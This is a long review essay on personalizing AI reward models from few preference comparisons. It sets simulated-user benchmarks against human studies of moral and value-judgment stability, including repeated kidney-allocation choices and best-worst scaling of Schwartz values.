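Barreto and colleagues began with UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 pairs of chatbot responses, and defined 13 features that a program can compute exactly. Some are simple, such as the length of a response or the share of its words that are adverbs. Others depend on meaning, such as the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. A simulated user either likes or dislikes each feature, with equal strength, which makes 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. For each response, the program adds the values of the features the user likes and subtracts the values of those the user dislikes, then picks the response with the higher total.

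In the main experiments, the model was trained on the choices of 60 such users. It had no access to the 13 original features and had to learn 32 of its own. Given a few comparisons from each of 500 users outside the training set, it then predicted their choices on new pairs.

| Comparisons from each new user | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
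| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 70 | 78.4% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Personal profiles fitted to five comparisons predicted choices less accurately than a reward model that ignores who is choosing, which predicts 62.6 percent correctly. This is unsurprising because, with 32 weights and 30 or fewer answers, the best-fitting weights are almost never finite, and only the limited number of fitting steps stops them from growing indefinitely.

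The jump between five and ten comparisons looks oddly large next to the rises on either side. Barreto and colleagues tested the sizes below ten as an extension of the main experiment, so the exact number of comparisons at which the profiles match the unpersonalised model is uncertain. By ten comparisons, the profiles are about 8 points ahead. Going from 10 to 30 comparisons adds 6 points, although the figure for 30 has a margin of error of about 8 points. Going from 30 to 90 adds just over 2.

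Rival methods did much worse with ten comparisons. Fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, trained without rater numbers, gave 62.9 percent accuracy, no real improvement. This supports the shared design, since the useful features emerged only when the training data identified who had made each choice. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, performed at about chance when given the ten comparisons in their prompts. Barreto and colleagues suspect that both defaulted to a general standard for good responses, which has little to do with adverbs.

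### What a fixed rule leaves out

These simulated users always make the same choice when shown the same pair, even if the two totals are almost equal, so response stability is 100 percent by construction. Their preferences don't drift or depend on wording, and they have a view on every question. Two profiles of the same user could therefore differ only because they were inferred from different pairs.

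A perfect profile would therefore predict every choice, so the 21-point shortfall in accuracy after 90 comparisons must come from imperfect features or poorly fitted weights. The features are probably the main problem, because accuracy has nearly levelled off by then.

When simulated users answer by fixed rules, the error in the inferred weights also shrinks faster as answers accumulate. Once there are many answers, halving the error takes roughly twice as many without noise but four times as many with it. Noise-free curves therefore tend to underestimate how many comparisons real people would need to answer, and the underestimate grows as the error target gets stricter.

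Suppose real people had the same tastes as these users but gave their usual answer only 85 percent of the time. Even if their profiles were just as good, a model that predicted their usual answers with accuracy a would predict single answers with accuracy 0.5 + 0.7 × (a − 0.5). The personalised model's accuracy at ten comparisons would fall from 70.5 to 64.4 percent, and the unpersonalised model's would fall from 62.6 to 58.8 percent, so the benefit of personalisation would shrink from about 8 points to less than 6. In practice the profiles would also be worse, because one or two of each person's ten answers would differ from their usual ones.

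Barreto and colleagues also tried more lifelike users. They took eight public reward models, each trained on human preferences, and used seven as raters and the eighth as the new user. A second dataset provided ten such models. After they dropped the pairs on which nearly all the models agreed, their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases with 50 comparisons. They conjecture that the benefit would be larger with real people, because each reward model averages over many people and so hides some of their differences. They may be right about the differences, but averaging also hides people's inconsistency. A reward model gives a response the same score every time, so replacing it with a person would add noise as well as more varied preferences.

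### Users played by a language model

Shenfeld and colleagues call their version of the design PReF, and they use GPT-4o to play most of its simulated users. They defined two opposite traits for each of seven attributes, such as length, formality and humour. Each user prefers two traits from different attributes, which makes 84 users. For each user, they told GPT-4o to prefer responses with those two traits, such as concise and humorous ones, and recorded its choices on 100 pairs. GPT-4o had also written the responses in each pair to show contrasting traits.

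PReF was compared with two other methods, VPL and PAL. VPL uses a neural network to compress a user's answers into a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as input. PAL places users and responses as points in the same space and predicts that a user will prefer the responses nearest to them.

| Answers from a new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
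| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The caption labels these figures as win rates against the original model's responses, but the main text describes them as AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Either way, they aren't comparable with the accuracies above. With margins of error of about 2 points, PReF and VPL are tied after five answers, and PReF is clearly ahead after 20.

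Shenfeld and colleagues also report that 15 adaptive questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones, a reduction by a factor of about 2.7. For a noisy respondent with ten features and moderate tastes, perfect adaptive choice would reduce the number of questions by a factor of only about 1.45. One likely reason for the gap is that a user with two firm traits is unusually predictable. Another is that PReF selects pairs that differ widely. A language model told to prefer concise responses can easily choose between two of very different lengths, but people might find that harder.

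GPT-4o's answers can depend on which response comes first, so the researchers showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the two answers. This is sensible for building a dataset, but it removes some of the inconsistency that would affect a real profile, because someone like Maya would normally see each pair in only one order.

PReF's second dataset consists of synthetic choices based on PRISM, a collection of ratings that about 1,500 participants from many countries gave to responses in their own conversations with chatbots. PReF needs several people's choices on the same pair of responses, but PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so their ratings almost never overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o read each participant's profile and guess which response that person would prefer. They sampled 50 participants for every pair, which produced about 110,000 synthetic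 choices.

On this dataset, PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones 77 percent of the time after five answers and 80 percent after ten. Responses based on instructions participants had written for themselves won 62 percent. A language model also picked the winners, so the result shows that PReF can learn from a few answers how a language model portrays a person, but not whether that portrayal is accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they had to rely on role-play because they lacked overlapping human data. They also ran a small study with volunteers.

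Experiments in *PRISM-X* (2026) suggest that simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. GPT-4o, playing PRISM participants from their profiles, reproduced rough overall rankings but fell well short of people's own consistency when predicting individual judgements. The simulated users were also far more alike than the real ones and showed stronger position biases, so their errors differ from those that people make.

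### How much there is to learn about a simulated user

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 simulated users belong to two or four groups, and everyone in a group has the same preferences. One group cares most about helpfulness, for example, and another about honesty. The method finds existing users whose predicted choices match a new user's answers and averages those users' profiles, giving the closest matches the most weight. With four groups and 16 answers from each new user, it correctly predicted 61.6 percent of choices, compared with 55.7 percent for an unpersonalised model.

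With two groups, the unpersonalised model predicted 62 percent of choices correctly overall, with 75 percent on pairs where the groups agreed and 50 percent where they disagreed. VPL, a personalised method, did no better, with 73 and 50 percent. It had learned the groups' shared preferences but nothing about the individual user making the choice. The accuracy of a personalised model is hard to interpret without this breakdown.

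Two perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to place someone in one of four groups. The same reasoning gives a minimum number of questions for the other simulated populations. The minimum rises at 85 percent stability, because each answer then carries at most 0.39 bits.

| Simulated users | Possible users | Fewest answers without noise | Fewest answers at 85% stability |
|---|---|---|---|
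| Choi and colleagues, four groups | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, two traits each | 84 | 7 | 17 |
| Barreto and colleagues, 13 likes or dislikes | 8,192 | 13 | 34 |

These are the fewest answers that could identify a user with near certainty if all possible users are equally common. (Barreto and colleagues' simulated users each had a 70 percent chance of liking any given feature, which lowers their figures to 12 and 30.) Much of the success with 5 to 50 comparisons is therefore due to how little there was to learn about each user. Real people's weights can take any value, so no number of answers can identify them exactly.

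Choi and colleagues also tested, in effect, how label noise affects accuracy. They trained separate models for individual users on labels guessed by another network, about 85 percent of which were correct. These models were 58 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for models trained on each group's true labels. They attribute the gap to the noisy labels, but the network's mistakes were probably systematic, which may reduce accuracy more than a person's random mistakes would.

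### Methods that track uncertainty

A program could at least record how unsure it is about each user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe each user by a normal distribution instead of a single point. Every comparison contributes its own estimate, with its own variance, and precise estimates count for more. The variance of the combined estimate is given by

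1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₙ²

The program compares this distribution with a set of typical preference styles and gives more weight to the closer ones. If those styles disagree about a pair of responses, the program moves its prediction towards 50 percent. For example, a score difference of 1.10 normally means a 75 percent chance of choosing the first response, but the program lowers that to about 70 percent if the styles' score differences have a variance of 2.

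This corrects some overconfidence. On PRISM's human ratings, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 points for an unpersonalised model to 2.7. But the method has no direct measure of inconsistency. Each new comparison makes σ smaller, even if it contradicts an earlier one. If Maya picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, σ still shrinks, as if her preferences were now better known. The contradiction has only an indirect effect, by moving her estimate between the styles, where they are more likely to disagree. Lee and colleagues attribute uncertainty to scarce data and varied preferences, neither of which covers a person changing their answer to the same question.

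The method predicted simulated users' choices far more accurately than real users' choices. For new users in PersonalLLM, a dataset that simulates people with reward models, it predicted 95.1 percent of choices, against 90.5 for an unpersonalised model. For new users in PRISM, which contains real people's choices, the figures were 61.6 and 60.2. PReF reached 94.4 percent on PersonalLLM users from its training data but 81.1 on new ones, which was worse than the unpersonalised model. That comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but it suggests that fitting a new person from a few answers is the main difficulty, even without human noise.

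### Methods that assume there is no noise

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) openly assumes that a user's choices are consistent and noise-free. Its method, UserAlign, tries to find the response a person would like best among 20 or 40 candidates. It tracks every set of weights that could still be correct and asks about pairs that would narrow them down. Under the Bradley-Terry model this is slow, because an unexpected answer is always possible and no single choice can rule much out. UserAlign therefore treats each choice as noise-free, so that it can discard every set of weights that disagrees with it.

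The drawback is that one slip can rule out the person's true weights. If a person gives their usual answer 85 percent of the time, the chance that they do so on every question is 44 percent for five questions and 20 percent for ten. If no weights fit all the answers, the program uses the weights that fit best, but it can't detect a slip that is consistent with the other answers.

Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short session on one task. They also tested it in a simulation about food with two features, spiciness and plant-based protein, where UserAlign outperformed the alternatives both for consistent users and for users with Bradley-Terry noise. UserAlign also beat random questioning in a test with 960 paid participants. The assumption seems reasonable for their purpose, since slightly wrong weights can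 still lead to a good choice of meal. It would be much harder to defend for a profile meant to describe someone's values or to last beyond the session.

### A useful noise test

Noise is easy to add to a simulation. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), the simulated users follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they sometimes choose the response with the lower score. But the amount of noise is the same for every user and is given to the program in advance. Each user's weights also stay fixed during the session. Real users differ in how consistently they choose, and the size of these differences can't be determined from their choices alone.

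A more informative test would vary the noise between users, hide its level from the program, and repeat the experiment with average response stability at, for example, 95, 85 and 70 percent. The developer would build two profiles of each simulated user from separate sets of comparisons, then report how often the two profiles favour the same response and how often profiles of two different users do. This would measure reliability directly, unlike the accuracy figures above. Because the true weights are known in a simulation, the developer could also score predictions against each user's usual answers, to distinguish an inaccurate profile from a user who answers inconsistently.

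Some simulated users should answer at random, to test whether the program detects that it has learned nothing about them. Others should change their weights between two sessions. For each noise level, the results should include the number of comparisons needed for a personal profile to beat the average one. That number was between 5 and 10 for Barreto and colleagues' noise-free users, and it is at least 16 for noisy users with moderate tastes when profiles are estimated without shrinkage.

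Such a test would still need a realistic noise level, which only data from people can supply. How good Lee and colleagues' 61.6 percent on PRISM is depends on that level. The model has covered about three quarters of the distance from chance to the best possible score if participants would give their usual answers 65 percent of the time, but only a third if they would do so 85 percent of the time. Researchers would have to ask people the same questions twice to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

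## Choosing which patient gets a kidney, asked again over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people the same question as many as 20 times. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In Study One they saw four facts about each patient: the decades of life a transplant would add, the number of child dependents, daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis, and past serious crimes. In Study Two they saw five: years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weekly hours of work expected after the transplant, and obesity.

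Each session contained 60 comparisons, and participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. The same six comparisons appeared in every session, once each in Study One and twice each in Study Two. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and the facts to make the repeats harder to recognise. Apart from two attention checks, the other comparisons were random.

Choosing which patient gets a kidney has the same form as the comparisons used to infer a value profile, and the patients' features are given in plain words and numbers. So if someone changes their answer, the reason can't be that they read a chatbot's response differently the second time.

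The results cover only people who gave at least 300 answers: 19 of the 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of the 82 in Study Two. People who stay that long probably answer more carefully than those who drop out, so the figures may be somewhat better than they would be for the general public.

### How often people changed their answers

Boerstler and colleagues chose three of the six repeated comparisons to be easy and three to be controversial.

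| Repeated comparisons | Share of choices for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Study One, easy | 99%, 99.5%, 99% | 99%, 99.5%, 99% |
| Study One, meant to be controversial | 92%, 92%, 59% | 95%, 94%, 90% |
| Study Two, easy | 99%, 99.7%, 99.5% | 99%, 99.6%, 99.4% |
| Study Two, controversial | 63%, 53%, 72% | 86%, 86%, 88% |

Participants almost never changed their answers on the easy comparisons. On the four that divided people, they gave their usual answer 86 to 90 percent of the time, but consistency varied widely between people. On any one controversial comparison in Study Two, between 15 and 23 people chose the same patient every time, while three or four chose each patient about half the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six comparisons. Allowing for this variation, two answers by one person to the same controversial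 comparison would match about 80 percent of the time.

Measured stability is also slightly too high, because the researchers work out a person's usual answer from the same answers they are scoring. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would appear 59 percent stable on average over 20 answers, and 62 percent over ten, because one answer would usually come up more often by chance.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Leaving out quick answers did not raise stability, and people took longer when they went against their usual choice. On one comparison, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they did so and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either. In two of Study Two's comparisons, the patients differed on all five features, but average stability was 99 percent on one and 86 percent on the other.

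How close the decision was mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry weights to each participant's answers and used them to score the patients. On the controversial comparisons in Study Two, the gap between the two patients' scores correlated at 0.43 with stability. Part of that correlation comes from the method, because the repeated answers helped to set the weights, and splitting those answers evenly pulls the two scores together. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts a correlation in the same direction even for a person whose values never change. With fixed weights, someone gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time when the scores differ by 1.8, and 99 percent when they differ by 4.6. Inconsistent answers to close comparisons are therefore not in themselves a sign of changing values.

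Boerstler and colleagues worry that the least stable answers are also the most useful to a program, because close calls reveal how a person trades off the differences between patients. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for less stable answers on close calls, and under it those answers are still the most informative. The instability becomes a problem if people are more erratic on close calls than the model predicts, perhaps because they guess instead of weighing the patients. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that adaptive questioning assumes that preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of the questions, that the model has the right form, and that noise is limited. Research in moral psychology gives reasons to doubt all of these assumptions for moral judgments.

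### Comparing whole sessions

Six repeated comparisons can't show whether someone's whole profile has changed. Boerstler and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and used it to predict the choice in every possible comparison. They then counted how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice. They used both logistic regressions, which are closely related to the Bradley-Terry model, and random forests, which combine many decision trees and can capture more complicated rules.

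To learn how well the method works on someone whose priorities never change, the researchers also simulated a person who follows a fixed rule. In Study One, this person gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents. If the patients are tied on dependents, it goes to the one who drank less, then to the one with fewer crimes, then to the one who would gain more life. The simulated person answered the same comparisons as the real participants.

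| Average agreement between models | Two different people | Same person, two sessions | Simulated person, two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study One, random forest | 75.2% | 80.9% | 88.3% |
| Study One, logistic | 79.9% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| Study Two, random forest | 73.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| Study Two, logistic | 77.7% | 82.7% | 89.3% |

Real people were less consistent in their answers than the simulated person was. Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that participants change how they decide from one session to the next.

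The last column shows how much of the disagreement is estimation error. The simulated person always follows the same rule, yet the random forests from two sessions still disagree on nearly 12 percent of comparisons. The models can represent the rule, at least in Study One, where each feature has three levels and a logistic regression with weights in the ratio 27 to 9 to 3 to 1 would reproduce it exactly. But sixty answers are too few to find those weights. In Study One, estimation error of this kind accounts for 11.7 of the 19.1 points by which the participants' random forests fall short of perfect agreement, leaving 7.4 points to explain.

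Those 7.4 points could be noise. The simulated person has fixed values and answers with perfect consistency, but a real person with fixed values can still give an unusual answer now and then. Each unusual answer changes the fitted model a little, and the unusual answers differ between sessions, so the two sessions produce different models even though the person's values haven't changed.

The large-sample formula for standard errors gives a rough estimate of this effect's size for the logistic models. If someone's weights never changed and they gave their usual answer to random comparisons 90 percent of the time on average, their session models would agree on about 89 percent of comparisons in Study One and 88 percent in Study Two. If they gave their usual answer 80 percent of the time, the models would agree on about 83 and 81 percent. The participants' averages, 84.8 and 82.7 percent, are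 between these estimates.

Their true stability on random comparisons was probably nearer 90 percent than 80, since random forests predicted about 90 percent of their answers. At that level, the formula leaves several percentage points unexplained. But the formula is too optimistic when a model has to fit eight or ten weights to 60 answers, as these models did because they had separate weights for each patient's features. People also don't add up weights exactly. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), based on interviews with 20 people about similar choices, describes participants who ignored small differences, or who counted time on the waiting list only when the patients were otherwise alike. A model that can't represent such rules will fit each session's random comparisons slightly differently.

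So noise may explain all of the gap or only most of it. A fairer comparison would use a simulated person with fixed weights who is as inconsistent as the real participants. If the real participants still agreed with themselves less than the simulated person did, that would be evidence that their weights had changed.

Boerstler and colleagues also find it surprising that people agreed with themselves only about 5 or 6 points more than with other people. This comparison makes individual profiles look less distinctive than they are, because the models used to compare different people were each fitted to all of a person's sessions, or 300 to 600 answers, while those used to compare people with themselves were fitted to about 60. Using the Spearman-Brown formula, we can estimate that two different people's logistic models would agree on about 76 percent of comparisons in Study One and 73 percent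 in Study Two if they also came from single sessions. People would then agree with themselves 9 or 10 points more than with others, about twice the published difference. That difference is still modest because the participants had much in common, with most favouring the patient who had more to gain.

### Four hundred people and three to five sessions

In a larger study, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to complete five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session again had 60 comparisons, and six of them were repeated twice in every session. The patients now differed on up to eight features, including their chance of rejecting the new kidney. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five.

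On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The true rates of departure are probably higher, because someone who completed three sessions saw each repeated comparison only six times. With so few repeats, a person who answered by tossing a coin would appear, on average, to give their usual answer 66 percent of the time.

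Keswani and colleagues argue that this instability is more than random noise, because people were less stable when the decision was close, when they used more features and when they took longer to answer. But random noise could also explain the first and third patterns. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that even someone with fixed weights will be less stable on close decisions, and slow answers tend to go with close decisions.

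A better test is whether agreement between sessions depends on the time between them. If two sessions differ only through noise, it shouldn't matter whether they are two days or eight days apart. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each session and measured how far each pair of models agreed beyond chance. Agreement fell as the gap grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. This is evidence that something changed, but the effect is weak, since elapsed time accounts for only about 1.4 percent of the variation in ranks. Learning the task, rather than a change in values, could also explain the drop. Pairs of sessions that are far apart are more likely to include a person's first, when people may answer more erratically.

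Keswani and colleagues then split the participants into four groups, dividing them at the median by how stable their answers were and by how well their session models agreed. To see how well an AI system could predict each group's answers, they trained a small neural network on one session of a person's answers and tested it on the later sessions. The table gives the error rates that their regression implies for a network trained on the first session.

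| Answers | Session models | People | Error 10 comparisons after training | Error 240 comparisons after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | 15% | 17% |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | 23% | 23% |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | 17% | 22% |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | 27% | 31% |

When the researchers trained and tested on answers from all sessions together, error was 16 points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers showed a gap of only 5 points, but it predicted all four groups worse. These gaps could appear even if nobody's values changed, because when people answer inconsistently, their next answer is hard to predict even a minute later.

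The rise in error over time is stronger evidence of change, because noise at a constant level would leave the error flat. But the rise is only 2 to 5 points, and it doesn't match how stable each group was. Error rose most among people whose session models were stable, and didn't rise among those with stable answers and unstable models. When the network learned from the second session instead, error rose faster in the most stable group than in the least stable one. Some people's values may have shifted, but growing boredom would also make later answers harder to predict.

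Two of the study's measures may overstate how much people changed. "Model shift", which is meant to show how far a person has redistributed importance between features, is a running total of squared changes from each session to the next. It can only go up, and estimation error in every session pushes it up further. Keswani and colleagues report that it rose strongly in the least stable group, with a correlation of 0.74 between sessions and shift, but a noisy group with constant weights would show the same pattern. The measure used to classify participants' models as stable or unstable is also a sum over consecutive sessions. As defined, it adds four numbers for someone who completed five sessions and two for someone who completed three, so people may count as unstable partly because they dropped out early.

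The evidence of change is better among participants with stable answers, who relied more and more over the sessions on whichever feature mattered most to them. Noise doesn't produce a steady trend like that. Keswani and colleagues consider two explanations, both of which would lead to the same choices. People may have worked out what they cared about as they made more choices, or they may have become tired and started taking a shortcut.

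Both kidney studies collected data that could distinguish noise from drift more directly. In Study Two and the larger study, each repeated comparison appeared twice within a session and again in later sessions. Drift would make answers from the same session match more often than answers from different sessions. The published stability figures combine all the answers, so they don't show whether this happened.

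### Moral dilemmas judged three times

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, a study of moral dilemmas, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) did test whether changed answers last. They described six situations in which a character could cause one death to save five lives, such as by pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Participants rated whether the character should do it on a scale from 1 to 7, in three rounds held six to eight days apart. The researchers changed the characters' names after the first round to make participants less likely to remember their answers. The first two rounds had 288 participants, and the third had 241.

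Between the first two rounds, 8 to 20 percent of participants switched sides of the scale, depending on the dilemma, with an average of 14 percent. Between the second and third rounds, the average was 12 percent. People who switched in the first interval moved by 3.6 points on average, which is more than a small adjustment around the midpoint. The correlation between ratings was 0.66 over the first interval and 0.74 over the second. Almost half the participants didn't switch sides on any dilemma in the first interval, and most of the others switched on only one or two.

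Changed judgments generally didn't last, although they should have if people had changed their minds for a reason. Those who had switched sides once had about five times the odds of switching again a week later. Only 16 percent of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the switches. Scores on tests of reflective and open-minded thinking hardly predicted who would change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong warn that people often don't know why their judgments change, but all three results suggest that reasoned changes were a small minority. The kidney studies, with up to ten sessions per person, could also have tested whether changes persisted.

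*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) found similar stability in answers to such dilemmas and to two questionnaires about general moral statements. This suggests that the dilemmas may not be unusually hard, even though philosophers designed them to set one moral concern against another. Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, also obtained a correlation of 0.66, from 122 adults who answered dilemmas in two sessions. But their figure compares each person's average over five dilemmas, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's describes a typical single dilemma. Averaging several answers normally removes some of the noise, so the two figures aren't equivalent.

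Other research suggests that moral views are steadier than most. In five studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that the more people saw an attitude as a moral one, the less it changed over time, even after accounting for how certain or knowledgeable they said they were. This is compatible with the kidney results. A value profile has to be inferred from trade-offs, and someone who is sure that both need and fairness matter can still hesitate over a patient who has waited longer but would gain fewer years.

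### Which answer should a system follow?

Suppose Maya chose one patient on Monday and the other on Friday. An AI system deciding for her could follow her earlier answer, her later one, or the one she would give after thinking it over. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on why her answer changed. The system should use the later answer if she noticed something important, but keep the earlier one if she was tired on Friday.

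If the change was noise, the system should give both days equal weight. This is probably the best default, because these studies can attribute little of the instability to a change in values. Some training methods instead give recent choices more weight, which helps when people's values are changing but otherwise wastes data. With moderate differences in taste, reliability can reach 0.88 if the system combines two sessions of 60 comparisons each, and 0.79 if it discards the first.

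People sometimes have reasons for changing their answers. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, four of the 20 participants changed their view of whether a feature mattered while they were explaining it. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't count, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Others wanted more information than the comparison gave. If they assume one thing today and another tomorrow, their answers will change even though their values haven't. A program that records only the choices can't distinguish these cases, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

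The case for following reflective answers rests partly on whether reflection makes people more consistent. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports an experiment in which 1,313 participants judged five pairs of cases that were morally equivalent but described differently. At first, they gave inconsistent answers to 62 percent of the pairs. When they judged the cases again, average inconsistency fell by 23 percent if they saw the cases one at a time, and by 38 percent if they saw both cases of a pair on one screen. It fell by 48 percent if the researchers also showed them their first answers and asked whether these were consistent, although the extra reduction could have been due to chance.

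So a second look helps, especially if the conflict is easy to see, but 30 percent of the inconsistent pairs stayed exactly as inconsistent as before and 7 percent got worse. Asking people to check their own answers without such help will probably achieve less. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) found that they do, in two experiments with samples representative of the UK population.

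Reconsidering can change what people's answers favour, as well as make them more consistent. *Moral preference reversals* describes six studies in which participants judged killing one person directly to save many and killing one indirectly to save a few. Participants thought the direct killing was worse when they judged the acts separately, but thought the indirect killing was worse when they judged them together. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which thinking about reasons made people's answers to dilemmas more sensitive to moral norms. A profile built from reflective answers may therefore differ systematically from one built from quick choices, and greater consistency doesn't prove that the reflective profile is closer to what the person values.

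A developer could still make good use of reconsideration by showing Maya her two conflicting answers side by side, asking which she stands by and why, and letting her say she has no preference. The developer could then distinguish considered changes from slips in her profile. But the participants in *Fallible but improvable* revised their judgments within one short online experiment, so it is not yet known whether the revised answers would be any more stable a week later than the first ones were.

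## Ordering ten life values twice

In the kidney studies, a program inferred participants' values from their decisions about patients. Psychologists who study personal values usually ask people directly how important things like honesty, wealth and obedience are in their lives. These questions leave less to infer, so one might expect them to produce steadier profiles.

Much of this research uses ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Surveys often describe each value by a few examples.

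| Value | Examples |
|---|---|
| Benevolence | Helpful, honest, forgiving |
| Self-direction | Creativity, curious, freedom |
| Achievement | Successful, capable, ambitious |
| Security | Clean, national security, social order |
| Universalism | Protecting the environment, a world of beauty, unity with nature |
| Hedonism | Pleasure, enjoying life, self-indulgent |
| Stimulation | Daring, a varied life, an exciting life |
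| Tradition | Devout, accepting portion in life, humble |
| Conformity | Politeness, obedient, honouring parents and elders |
| Power | Social power, authority, wealth |

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) describes its two main oppositions. Self-direction and stimulation conflict with conformity, tradition and security, while power and achievement conflict with universalism and benevolence. People who give one value high priority tend to give low priority to the values opposite it.

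The original questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, has 57 items, which people rate from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The later Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people, such as someone to whom "being very successful is important", and asks respondents how similar they are to each. A weakness of ratings is that people call almost everything important. In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere gave the Schwartz Value Survey to 202 Western Australians, and four of the ten values had the same average rating, 4.36.

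### Picking the best and the worst

Lee, Soutar and Louviere's alternative was best-worst scaling, in which people see a small set of items and pick the most and the least important. The version used in recent experiments has 11 sets, of which six contain five values and the other five contain six values. Each value appears six times, and each pair of values appears together three times. A value's score is the number of times the person picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important, all divided by six. If Maya picks benevolence as most important four times and never as least important, its score is 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1.

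Each pick settles several pairwise comparisons at once. In a set of five, the most important value beats the other four, and the three values in between beat the least important one, which settles 7 of the 10 pairs. In a set of six, the same reasoning settles 9 of 15. The 22 picks therefore imply

6 × 7 + 5 × 9 = 87 pairwise results

These 87 comparisons give less information than 87 separate answers would, because one careless pick changes several of them at once. But they give more than 22 separate choices between two options, which carry at most 22 bits, whereas the 11 best-worst questions can carry up to 50. The 48 comparisons that the questions leave unsettled are all between values that the person placed in the middle of a set.

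### The same questions minutes later

Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, measured people's values twice within one short online session. In one experiment, 101 people dragged the ten values into order of importance twice. In another, 100 people completed the best-worst survey twice. In the last, 148 people completed the ranking and the survey once each.

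To compare the two orders, Liang and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's tau. Suppose Maya first orders four values as benevolence, self-direction, security, power, and later puts security ahead of self-direction. Four values make six pairs, of which five are in the same order as before and one is reversed, so

tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exact reversals and about 0 for unrelated orders. Ten values make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.82 means that about four pairs are reversed, and 0.55 means that about ten are.

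The experiments also varied how the values were described. Some participants saw only names, such as "benevolence", on both occasions. Some saw only examples, such as "helpful, honest, forgiving", and others switched from one to the other.

| Average tau between the two occasions | All participants | Same labels | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking twice | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Best-worst twice | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
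| One of each | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that best-worst scaling is the more reliable method. Because about a third of the participants in the first two experiments saw different labels the second time, the fairest comparison is between 0.82 and 0.55.

Some of that gap probably has other causes. Ranking forces people to separate values they consider equal, but best-worst scores can tie, and the version of tau used here adjusts for ties. On average, participants had about seven distinct scores for the ten values. For someone with seven, breaking the ties at random would lower a tau of 0.82 to between 0.71 and 0.77. The ranking task also shuffled its list, while the options in each best-worst set stayed in a fixed order, so a habit of picking from the top would have looked like consistency. Best-worst scaling also collected more answers, and that experiment took 8.6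 minutes on average, compared with 4.6 for ranking.

Strangely, rankings agreed better with best-worst scores (0.75) than with a second ranking (0.55). If rankings were simply noisy, their agreement with best-worst scores should be about 0.67, the geometric mean of the two methods' retest figures. The discrepancy may have arisen because the experiments had different participants, or because people hurried when asked to rank the same list again. Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, is more favourable to rankings. He had American adults pick the most and least important from every possible set of three political values out of five, and ranked lists collected from the same people after an election represented those choices quite accurately. But five values are much easier to rank than ten.

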